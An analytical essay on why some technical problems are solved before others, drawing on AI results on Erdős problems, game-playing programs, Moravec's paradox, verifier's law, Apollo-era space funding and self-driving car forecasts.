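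The forecaster missed a clue in the size of the rewards. If a reward of 1,000 has not attracted serious work on the robot by year 6, the effort required must still be more than 1,000, which means it was more than 8,000 in year 0. We can infer almost nothing about the puzzle game this way, because the effort it required in year 0 need only have been more than 8. A problem that stays unsolved for years is probably hard if a solution would be worth a lot, but it may be easy if a solution would be worth little.

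The opposite error is to assume that the old pace will continue after a success. A success can raise the reward for other problems by convincing investors and talented people that solutions are within reach. It can also lower the effort, because the winning team leaves behind methods and tools. If the success in programming in year 4 doubles the reward for every remaining problem and halves the effort, each ratio rises fourfold, which is equivalent to two halvings, or four years. Work on drug design then starts immediately, the robot moves from year 10 to year 6, and the puzzle game moves from year 12 to year 8. A forecaster who relied on the old pace would be too pessimistic about all three. Rewards can also fall once somebody has won the prestige of being first, just as spending on spaceflight fell after Apollo.

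### Evidence from the Erdős problems

To find out which effect dominates, researchers would need a list of problems compiled before AI attempted them, and a record of the cost and outcome of every attempt. Each further solution should cost more if selection dominates, as the easy problems run out. If spillovers from earlier successes dominate, the cost should fall faster than cheaper computing alone can explain.

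The closest thing to such a list is the collection of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American reports that AI tools helped to get about 100 of them marked as solved on a website in the months after October 2025. Most of this help was literature search, in which a model found an already published solution. When a model did produce a new proof, the mathematician Terence Tao thought the problem had most likely stayed open because nobody had seriously tried it, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He noticed that the more of the work AI did, the simpler the solution tended to be. He attributed this partly to selection, since people can run automated systems on hundreds of obscure problems and report only the ones they solve. The real success rate was one or two per cent in a database of attempts, according to a second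 Decoder article.

At that point the selection effect seemed to explain most of the successes, but this changed within months. Physics World reports that Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of a problem about a generalisation of prime numbers, and the model solved it. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 60 years. OpenAI then used AI to disprove Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A forecaster who had concluded that AI could solve only neglected problems would soon have been wrong.

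Solving one problem also helped people solve others. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that one AI result drew on a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that within days people were using related techniques to solve other important problems. Successes also attracted more effort. Tao warned in September 2026, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that even a rumour of someone working on a problem could set off a massive AI-powered attempt to solve it first. He feared that mathematicians would respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would make some later problems harder. He also thought good open problems were becoming scarce, which would strengthen the selection effect.

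Announcements can't show how these forces balance, because they report successes but not failed attempts. Epoch AI calls this "a numerator without a denominator". To get the denominator, it gave five AI systems the same open Erdős problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. At that rate a solution costs up to $300/0.03, or about $10,000, which is very little compared with the value of the time mathematicians have spent on many of these problems. The low percentage is compatible with rapid progress, because the problems that earlier models could solve were no longer on the list. Repeating the test on the same problems with later models would directly measure how fast the required effort is falling.

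### Chess, Go and Angry Birds

Chess is the clearest case of prestige attracting resources. In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) reports that from 1960 to 1990 a typical AI program had about one million instructions per second of computing power, which he considered less than that of an insect's brain. Computers became far cheaper over those thirty years, but funding fell and researchers spread it over more machines. Chess was the major exception. Moravec attributed this to its prestige, which had attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines. The number of move sequences that chess programs could explore rose ten-millionfold, and the programs reached champion level with about 3% of the processing power that Moravec estimated for a human brain.

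The chart is useful evidence because it measures effort by the machines people used, independently of when they succeeded. However, it does not measure prestige, which Moravec uses to explain the pattern. In a published exchange of messages (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to anybody. If the typical computer mattered, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If the largest mattered, the stall in typical computing power would not explain why other areas of AI lagged behind chess. A possible explanation, under the reward hypothesis, is that large machines existed but few other problems seemed worth their cost.

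Progress in Go followed a similar pattern once DeepMind started working on it, after years of what Christiano and colleagues describe as very low investment. DeepMind had more to gain than earlier Go programmers because it wanted methods for scientific problems, and better hardware had already reduced the effort needed.

The video game Angry Birds is a good example of a problem with low reward. The player fires birds from a slingshot at structures to destroy the pigs inside, and a child can learn it in minutes. Researchers have held a contest for programs that play it since 2012, and a survey of AI researchers listed it among the next games that machines would win. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten teams entered that year, nearly all from universities. The four best programs then played 45 people on new levels, and 44 of the people beat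 every program. The best person scored 178,290 points, and the best program scored 73,540.

The game was hard for programs because they had to play without the exact weight or friction of the blocks, choose from a continuous range of angles and speeds, and often plan more than one shot ahead. On one level, the player had to knock out wooden supports with the first bird so that stone blocks would fall and expose the pig to the second. Human players could easily see this, but no program solved the level. One team's program, which used deep reinforcement learning, the approach behind AlphaGo, did moderately well on levels it had trained on but scored zero in the contest.

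Several years later, Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) wrote in *AI Birds* that programs had still not come close to average players. Student projects had contributed much of the work on their own program, which had won the contest three times. AlphaGo, by contrast, was the work of a large professional team.

Low reward is part of the explanation, but the contest software also raises the effort for everyone. It runs in real time and a level can take two or three minutes, so a program cannot play millions of practice games as AlphaZero did. A rich laboratory could probably have avoided this problem by building a fast copy of the game, though nobody knows how well that would have worked. Stephenson and colleagues mention that a clone already existed for a companion contest in designing levels.

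General models have since made some progress on the game, though nobody developed them for it. *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2025) gave models a screenshot and asked for the angle and power of a shot. The best model solved 41% of 34 levels, while people without special expertise solved 65%. Random shots solve about 18%, according to *ICPRL* (2026). The models tested in 2025 date from the middle of that year or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

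According to ARC Prize's *SnakeBench*, the ARC Prize Foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Its ARC-AGI tests resemble Angry Birds in this respect, but every leading laboratory wants to score well on them. The foundation introduced the first test in 2019, and models took until 2024 to do about as well as people. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When it launched in March 2026, people solved all of them and every frontier model scored under 1%, according to eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup, and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The laboratories' attention and better general models must both have contributed, so the contrast with Angry Birds supports the reward hypothesis but doesn't isolate the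 effect of reward.

Progress in software and mathematics brings high rewards and takes relatively little effort because computers can check much of the work. Companies will pay for working code, while in mathematics the reward is mainly prestige and the chance to show publicly that a system can reason. The hypothesis predicts the rapid progress in both fields, but so do other explanations of why some problems are solved first.

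### Moravec's paradox

The best known of these other accounts is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard for them. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had time to refine these skills, and people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning, which Moravec called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is recent. If he was right, abstract reasoning seems difficult only because people are not yet good at it.

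Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a more careful version of this argument. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while storing the strengths of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution must therefore have shaped the brain's general design and how it learns, rather than specifying each connection. A skill should be hard for machines only if it is old and made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, but it faced little selection before humans, so computers easily overtook people at it.

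Erdil also proposes a way to estimate difficulty in advance. Where selection has been strong, nearly everyone performs well, and people think the skill is easy because the best are not far ahead of the average. Ability varies widely where selection has been weak, so Erdil expects AI to automate a task earlier if the best people are much better than the average person with the same training. One reader objected that Olympic gymnasts are also far better than most people. Another replied that gymnastics is not an ancient skill. This reader added that an ordinary person can walk a marathon in about four and a half times the record, but extra time would not help that person beat a chess champion.

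On this basis, Erdil expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and arts such as writing novels before it replaced plumbers, mechanics or surgeons. Two years later, his forecasts for mathematics and science and for software engineering look good. However, he expected early progress in software partly because training data was abundant, so the success of that forecast does not test the evolutionary argument separately.

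In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. A fair test would need a sample of all tasks, including those that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers find neither group interesting. Programmers solve the easy tasks routinely, and nobody makes progress on the hard ones. If 100 tasks are divided equally among the four combinations of easy and hard, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines. But if researchers leave out the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other. The paradox could therefore come entirely from the choice of tasks.

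Narayanan concluded that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict which will be easy or hard. He gave the example of computer vision, which people cited as a hard problem of the kind Moravec described until deep learning brought a breakthrough around 2012. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but putting them to use required graphics processors. He warned that people who expect robotics to stay hard because of the paradox may be similarly surprised.

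He shows that the paradox lacks evidence, but not that it is false, since he didn't draw a fair sample either. His criticism also applies better to the popular version of the paradox than to the original. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, an earlier forum post, distinguishes the slogan that hard tasks are easy for computers from the narrower claim that perception and movement take far more computation than reasoning. But the language models that reason best are among the most computationally intensive programs ever built, which counts against the narrower claim.

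Narayanan doubted that AI reasoning would become superhuman in open-ended fields such as law. He suggested the real obstacle might be a lack of verifiers, because nothing can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. The mathematical results later in 2026 do not contradict this, because experts or computers can check a proof.

### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made checking the centre of his account in 2025. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve and seconds to check. Other tasks are the reverse, such as a new diet, which anyone can invent in a sentence but which takes years to test. Verifier's law states that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is". A task is verifiable to the extent that:

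- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through checking at once;
- the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- solutions can receive graded scores, so that a system can tell a better failure from a worse one.

A network learns most when it can make many attempts and get a clear signal from each. Wei thinks this is why AI has progressed faster in the digital world than in the physical one. He predicted that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that has all five properties.

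Wei supports the law by pointing out that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he also remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would have trouble becoming popular, which is another selection effect. If researchers only build tests that are easy to check, the tests AI has passed will be easy to check even if ease of checking makes no difference to training. Evidence for the law has to come from comparing tasks that differ in how easy they are to check, such as proving a theorem and deciding which theorem is worth proving.

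Wei notes that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key or a good set of tests. DeepMind did this for AlphaProof by translating informal problems into Lean. Such work costs money, so people do it first where a solution is valuable. A large reward can therefore lead people to make a problem easier to check, as well as to try to solve it.

### Telling the accounts apart

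The table below shows roughly when each account would lead one to expect success on six problems. The judgements are approximate.

| Problem | Reward against effort | Moravec's paradox | Verifier's law | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | Early | Early | Early | Olympiad silver-medal standard in 2024 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Early, once computing was cheap | Late | Early | Breakthrough around 2012 |
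| Fluent conversation | Early | Disputed | Late | Routine since about 2022 |
| Angry Birds | Late | Late | Fairly late | Models behind ordinary people in 2025 |
| Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game | Late | Early | Early | Models far behind experts in 2026 |
| Household robot | Depends on the effort | Late | Late | No dependable general skill |

Formal proofs don't help us choose between the accounts, and Angry Birds helps only a little. Conversation is more informative because no checker can mark a good conversation, yet companies had strong reasons to want one and the internet was full of examples. A defender of verifier's law could reply that language models learned by predicting the next word, which is easy to check. But this applies the law to a different task, and a forecaster in 2015 would not have known which task to consider. Moravec's paradox is ambiguous here. People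 find conversation easy, which suggests it should be hard for machines, but Erdil counts language as a recently evolved skill and so expects machines to learn it before movement.

The card game Earthborne Rangers separates the accounts most clearly. The player reads rules, plans, makes choices and receives a score at the end. The game requires almost no perception or movement, and the result is trivial to check. Yet when Epoch AI had leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, play it 10 or 30 times and take notes as they went, their scores barely improved and stayed far below the expert level of 20 points out of 21. Presumably no laboratory had trained a model specifically to play it, since winning would bring little benefit. Verifier's law concerns how easy training would be, so Wei could fairly answer that models would master the game if somebody trained them on it. But a forecast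 based on the law would then also have to consider whether anybody is likely to do so.

Moravec's paradox and verifier's law both describe how much effort a problem takes, but not the reward for solving it. A forecaster could combine the three accounts by estimating effort from the variation among people that Erdil discusses and from Wei's five properties, then adjusting for how much anyone stands to gain from a solution.

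Without such outside estimates, the reward hypothesis is circular. Cotton-Barratt calls the ratio in his model "ex post" because it uses the costs and benefits as they turned out, which is fine in a model but useless for forecasting. If Go is solved early, one can conclude that it took little effort, and if household robots come late, one can conclude that they took a lot, so the hypothesis would fit any order. Measuring the effort people have already put in does not solve this either, since a lot of effort may mean that a problem is hard or just that it is popular.

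A proper test would require researchers to estimate reward and effort before the problems are solved. They could record the prize money, market size or likely publicity for each problem on a list, have experts estimate the effort, and publish the predicted order. If the effort estimates alone predicted the order as well as the ratio of reward to effort did, reward would add nothing to the forecast. Angry Birds would be a good problem to include, because the hypothesis implies that a well-funded team could beat the best players fairly quickly. If such a team tried and failed for years, difficulty rather than lack of interest would have to explain why the game had gone unsolved for so long.

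## Spaceflight: forecasts too cautious before Apollo and too bold after it

A reward can draw people to a problem and then disappear once somebody has won it, as happened in spaceflight. In the 1950s, some eminent people dismissed the idea of travelling to the Moon. By the late 1960s, many experts expected astronauts to reach Mars by the 1980s. Both groups were wrong mainly about what governments would pay for, and only partly about what rockets could do.

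### Doubts before Sputnik

Richard Woolley became Astronomer Royal, then Britain's most senior post in astronomy, at the start of 1956. That year, a journalist asked him about flying saucers and trips to the Moon. He called writing about space travel "utter bilge" and added that going to the Moon "would cost as much as a major war". Dworetsky, of University College London, gave this account in a letter to *Times Higher Education* to correct a popular story, in which Woolley declared that "space travel is bunk" a few weeks before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Pharos (1956), a columnist in the *Spectator*, also reported the words "utter bilge" at the time. In a longer version in Watson's *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley doubted anybody would ever put up enough money and said that astronomers would learn more if they spent it on equipment.

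The three accounts differ in wording, but two show that Woolley objected largely to the cost, which he estimated well. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion and the Korean War had cost the United States about $30 billion, both in the money of the time. As Dworetsky observes, Woolley's mistake was to discount the possibility that a major power would spend so much on national prestige.

The American inventor Lee De Forest made a worse forecast in early 1957. He declared that people would never reach the Moon "regardless of all future scientific advances", as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson recalls in Natural History. Apollo 11 landed people there twelve years later.

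Not everyone shared their views. The Spectator's *Going Up* (1957), a book review from four months before Sputnik, describes an "almost universal acceptance" of ideas about space travel and places the Astronomer Royal in a "crackpot fringe". The reviewer belonged to the British Interplanetary Society and was hardly neutral. Still, judging how surprising Sputnik was by Woolley's remark repeats the mistake of judging how surprising AlphaGo was by one pessimistic expert.

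### Mars by the 1980s

Forecasts became optimistic well before anyone landed on the Moon. Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists* reports a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which 82 scientists agreed that by 2000 a permanent lunar base would have been in place for a long time and people would have landed on Mars. Tyson quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as writing in January 1967 that most experts thought a Mars landing was possible by 1985. A month later, a magazine reported that RAND forecast a 60% probability of a crewed lunar base by 1986.

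In the same year, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included permanent installations on the Moon and recoverable boosters for cheaper launches. A panel of experts later graded the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002). About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication proved correct, but no more than half did in any other field, including aerospace.

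Overall, the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate, whereas Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, although he notes that many of the forecasts were ambiguous. Albright asks whether Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, made computing easier to predict. Customers also paid for each improvement in computing, while a lunar base needed a government to fund the whole project.

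The official forecast came in September 1969, two months after Apollo 11. President Nixon had asked a Space Task Group, led by Vice President Spiro Agnew, what the United States should do next in space. In NASA's *Report of the Space Task Group, 1969* (1969), the group called the Moon landing "a beginning - and not an end" and concluded from "the Apollo success and other achievements" that NASA could land people on Mars within 15 years.

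The earliest date the group considered was 1981. Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the Saturn V Moon rocket, had presented a plan for that date in August. Two ships with six people each would leave Earth orbit in November 1981, reach Mars the following August and return in August 1983. The group tied each date to a budget, at a time when NASA was spending about $4 billion a year:

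| Plan | NASA's annual spending | First crewed mission to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest possible | Limited only by technology | 1981 |
| Option I | $8–10 billion in 1980 | Mid-1980s |
| Option II | $5.7 billion in 1976, nearly $8 billion in the early 1980s | 1986 |
| Option III | $5.7 billion in 1976 | No date |
| Lowest budget | $2–3 billion | None, and no crewed flights after the Apollo programme and its follow-up missions |

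The group rejected the fastest plan as too expensive, and Agnew and the head of NASA recommended Option II. Nixon thought the proposals cost far too much and did not act on them, according to NASA's *55 Years Ago*.

### Why the money stopped

NASA received about 4.4% of US federal spending in 1966 and about 1% by 1975. The decline began three years before the Moon landing, so forecasters in 1969 could have seen it. By the time the task group reported, annual spending had dropped by a third from its peak of almost $6 billion, and the workforce had shrunk from 420,000 to 190,000. NASA had shut down the Saturn V production line in 1968, after ordering 15 rockets.

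The task group even recorded the main reason. It wrote that the race with the Soviets "has been won" for the time being, and that the public no longer felt the frustration over Soviet successes that had helped win support for Apollo. President Kennedy had told NASA's leaders in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space" and that only beating the Soviet Union could justify the expense, an aim that one successful landing achieved.

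NASA cancelled three of the planned Moon landings in 1970, and the last crew returned in December 1972. Tyson adds that the Saturn V's manufacturers destroyed their specialised tools and the skilled workers moved to other projects. Options II and III would have required $5.7 billion in 1976, but NASA spent about $3.7 billion that year, or about $2.4 billion in 1969 prices, which was within the task group's lowest budget. The group had warned that crewed flight would have to stop at that level, and the United States launched nobody into space between July 1975 and April 1981. NASA did better than the warning in one respect, because it developed the space shuttle during those years.

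### What more money would not have fixed

More money would have bought more Saturn V rockets, the cancelled Moon landings and probably an earlier space station. It is less clear that it would have put people on Mars by 1986, because Mars is a much harder destination than the Moon:

- **Distance.** The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. Mars is at least 55 million kilometres away, more than 140 times as far, and good opportunities to launch come only about every two years.
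- **Duration.** Apollo 11 took eight days, while von Braun's mission would have taken 640. A crew in trouble on the way to the Moon could be home within days, as Apollo 13 showed in 1970. A crew on the way to Mars would need equipment that kept working for months without spare parts from Earth.
- **Mass.** Von Braun's two ships would have weighed about 1,450 tonnes together before leaving Earth orbit. An Apollo mission weighed about 135 tonnes at the same stage.

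A bigger budget could have paid for the extra mass, but a full test of life support for a 640-day mission takes 640 days regardless of spending. The task group knew that NASA first had to study the physical and psychological effects of such long flights. It still thought a 1981 launch was achievable if that work started early.

The shuttle gives some idea of how reliable the group's dates were for funded projects. Under Option II, it would have flown in 1977. When Nixon approved it in January 1972, NASA expected the first orbital flight in 1979, but it came in 1981. The group had wanted a vehicle that flew routinely, like an airliner, and greatly reduced costs. Instead, sending a kilogram to orbit cost about $55,000 in the shuttle era (Brown, 2026, *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000*). A tight development budget forced NASA to accept a partly reusable design, so money explains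 some of this failure too. But even a well-funded Mars programme would probably have run years late.

### Forecasts that depend on effort

In *Promising The Moon* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), the blogger Scott Alexander uses spaceflight to answer people who think technology has stalled since 1969. He complains that futurists imagine something impressive, predict that fifty years of hard work will achieve it, and then look for somebody to blame fifty years later, when hardly anyone has done the work. He argues that technology usually advances towards what is useful and profitable unless a government or a tycoon pays for something else. For example, nobody has colonised Antarctica, although it is a much easier place to live than Mars.

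On this view, the forecast that NASA could reach Mars by 1986 with a budget of $8 billion a year is untested, because nobody provided the budget. RAND's forecast of a 60% chance of a lunar base by 1986 had no such condition, at least as the magazine reported it, so its failure counts against the forecasters. One of Alexander's readers objected that a list of inventions since 1969 can't show that progress hasn't slowed unless it is compared with the 45 years before. That is a fair criticism of his broader case for technology, but it doesn't affect his point about Mars.

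A conditional forecast can also become an excuse, because a project can nearly always be said to have needed more money. Someone who wants a date has to estimate the chance of the effort as well. If Mars was out of reach without the money, then

P(Mars by 1986) = P(the money lasts) × P(Mars by 1986, if the money lasts)

Suppose a forecaster in 1969 thought a programme had an 80% chance of succeeding if it stayed funded, but only a 25% chance of staying funded. The forecast for success should then have been 20%. These numbers are invented, but the falling budget and the closed production line were good reasons to doubt that the funding would last.

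### Crewed flight and launch costs in late 2026

In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first people to travel there since 1972 (Cutmore, *Artemis II in pictures*, 2026). They went farther from Earth than anyone before them but did not land. The next mission, Artemis III, will stay in Earth orbit to practise docking with lunar landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. NASA said in October that the mission was on track for the summer of 2027 (Fortune, *Elon Musk's SpaceX and Jeff Bezos' Blue Origin will face off*, 2026). NASA is aiming for a landing in 2028, 56 years after the last one, and will not choose between the landers until tests show which is better (CBS News, *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, 2026).

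Launch costs have fallen much further. Choi's *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960* (2026) describes a study that found costs could fall by nearly as much again by 2040. Nexithon Technologies' *The Launch-Price Paradox* (2026) gives a list price of about $3,175 per kilogram for a full load on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which has a reusable booster. Small customers pay $7,000 per kilogram for a place on a shared flight, up from $5,000 in 2019. SpaceX's larger Starship has no published price yet. Some projections put it below $100 per kilogram, but Brown points out that this depends on reusing the whole rocket, flying often and filling it each time.

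These savings have depended on how much cargo people launched. Space Daily's *Rocket launch costs are falling faster than steamship freight did* (2026) reports that the price per kilogram fell by 21.2% with each doubling of the total cargo launched. At that rate, a 96% fall takes between 13 and 14 doublings. Another 90% fall would take almost ten more, bringing the total to about 800 times what it is now. A forecast of such a fall by 2040 therefore assumes either enormous growth in traffic or rockets that cut costs much faster than they have in the past.

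### Whether effort on AI will last

NASA's spending fell by a third in the three years before the task group reported, whereas spending on AI has so far risen. Cottier and Rahman estimate that the cost of training the largest AI models has doubled about every eight months, a rate that makes it more than twenty times as high after three years. AI companies also sell what they build, so one success can help pay for the next. Apollo's only customer was the US government, which wanted to win the race to the Moon.

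Tyson argues that only war, greed and the celebration of royal or religious power have ever sustained very expensive projects. The first two apply to AI, since governments see military uses and companies expect profits. This makes an abrupt end like Apollo's less likely, though a few companies pay for most of the largest training runs, and they could all cut their spending at the same time.

Effort on the milestones themselves faded, much as it did after Apollo. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, after it beat Ke Jie, and also moved on from StarCraft. It spent the money on general models and scientific problems instead. A forecaster who assumed in 2019 that DeepMind would keep working on StarCraft until it dominated the game would have been wrong, even though total spending on AI grew quickly.

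Several things could still make AI resemble spaceflight:

- **Power.** Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and new power stations and transmission lines can take years to build. Beyond some point, extra money would buy little extra speed.
- **Chips.** Very few companies can make the most advanced chips. A war, an export ban or a shortage of factories could hold back everyone who depends on them.
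- **Capital.** If training costs double every eight months and revenue doubles every twelve, costs take up twice as large a share of revenue every two years. Investors can cover the difference for a while, but eventually costs have to grow more slowly or revenue faster.
- **A deliberate slowdown.** Governments or the laboratories themselves could limit training because of an accident or a fear of losing control. This would be the closest parallel to Apollo, because a political decision could take effect long before anyone reached a technical limit.

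Any of these would make forecasts based on recent growth too optimistic, but AI would probably lose less of its capability than spaceflight did. Spaceflight lost the Saturn V when the rocket's factories closed, whereas people can copy a trained model's file. Published methods also get cheaper to use, as with Jang's rebuilding of AlphaGo.

### Brooks's comparison with early aviation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks more effort on current methods will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. His essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, from about 2020, compares AI with flight. In the analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards produced balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, then supplied an engine light enough for powered flight. Reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which takes rockets. Rockets work on different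 principles from aeroplanes, so no amount of work on aeroplanes will get anyone there.

On this basis, Brooks predicts that AI will transform economies and everyday life, as aviation did, and that people will remain involved in most uses of it for many decades. He expects deep learning to be replaced and to look quaint and wasteful of energy in hindsight. He also thinks human-level intelligence will take a long time, and that nobody can say how long because nobody knows how hard the problem is. As an illustration, he points out that if the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have worked out whether such rockets would reach the Moon.

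He admits that he held these beliefs first and then looked for an analogy to fit them. The analogy also assumes that human-level intelligence needs different principles, which is the point in dispute. By late 2026, the leading systems were still based on deep learning, and they had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Brooks could reply that these systems are only better aeroplanes. To make his claim testable, he would have to name abilities that deep learning will never achieve.

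One of his readers pointed out another difference, which is that there is nothing useful between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful systems between today's AI and human-level intelligence. This matters for funding as well as for technology, because a company can sell each of those systems and use the income to develop the next. That income could also encourage companies to keep improving their existing technology even if human-level intelligence requires a different approach.

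Even if Brooks is right that new principles are needed, the delay might be short. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, only 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and people walked on the Moon 43 years after that. Someone who studied only aeroplanes in 1910 could have correctly predicted that aeroplanes would never reach the Moon, but would have had no way to tell when another kind of vehicle would.

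## Robotics, driving and medicine: from demonstration to dependable work

Even when funding lasts, a useful service can come many years after a convincing demonstration. Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and the resulting company, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020. In 2026, its cars still had trouble with closed freeway lanes. A driverless taxi or a household robot has to work almost every time, in conditions its makers don't choose, whereas AlphaGo had to win a few games with its makers on hand.

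### Why the last failures take so long to remove

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it will finish 99% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
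|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In a ten-step demonstration these three robots would look much alike, although the first makes a hundred times as many mistakes as the last.

The formula assumes that the robot can't recover from a mistake. If it notices every failed step and gets one more try, a step goes wrong only when both attempts fail. With a 99% success rate per attempt, that happens 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, so the first robot would finish 99% of its 100-step tasks. Noticing and retrying failed steps can help as much as making each attempt a hundred times less likely to fail, but not when the mistake can't be undone, as with a broken glass or a collision.

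A run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. A robot that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts requires about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Companies also choose which videos to publish, so the published videos may leave out failures.

Most of the remaining work is on rare cases. Suppose drivers can meet a million kinds of problem, and that the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. If engineers fix them in order of frequency, the first thousand fixes prevent 52% of all occurrences and the next thousand only another 5%. This invented example shows how a team can keep working at the same pace while its progress seems to stall.

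Engineers also don't know in advance what the rare cases are. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, from 2023, argues that people discover the full extent of some problems only as they solve them. Until a car can stay in its lane, nobody learns how it reacts to windblown rubbish, and until it copes with rubbish, it won't cover enough miles to meet many fire engines. Hardly anyone foresaw that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Cancer researchers similarly found that drugs that worked for one patient failed for another, and came to see cancer as many diseases. Early forecasts for such problems tend to be too optimistic because they leave out work that nobody has discovered yet. Go was different, since its rules defined the whole problem from the start.

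Educating Silicon's *On the ordering of miracles*, also from 2023, proposes that the timing of AI successes depends mainly on how many errors people will tolerate and how much training data exists. An image generator is useful even if only half its pictures are good. Human drivers have a collision every 20,000 to 500,000 miles, so if each tenth of a mile counts as one output, a car has to get between 200,000 and 5 million outputs right for each collision. For language models, halving the avoidable error takes roughly ten times as much data. At that rate, going from acceptable art to acceptable driving would take about 15 orders of magnitude more data, which nobody could collect. The post says that the rule does not apply directly to driving and predicts, correctly as it turned out, that new techniques would solve such problems sooner than the rule implies.

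### Self-driving cars

The modern race to build driverless cars began with three contests held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles set off on a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert, and the best got stuck after about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 took place on the streets of a disused air base, where the cars had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving vehicles. Six of the eleven finalists completed it.

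Anyone who extrapolated from those three and a half years would have expected driverless cars in cities quite soon. But the air base had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the winner needed to succeed only for one day. The companies that hired the contestants went on to make promises like these:

| Year | Who | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years | Selected riders in 2017, mostly with a human at the wheel; an open driverless service in 2020 |
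| 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford | Taxis without steering wheels or pedals in 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022 |
| 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed |

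*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 such forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and all of them missed their deadlines. Brooks adds that none has come true even late, but by his strict standard, a car that can call a remote person for help is not really self-driving. Executives also had investors to impress, so their promises are a poor measure of what engineers believed.

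A service can collapse quickly, as Cruise's did. In 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and the company was slow to disclose the dragging. General Motors suspended the service within weeks and ended it in 2024.

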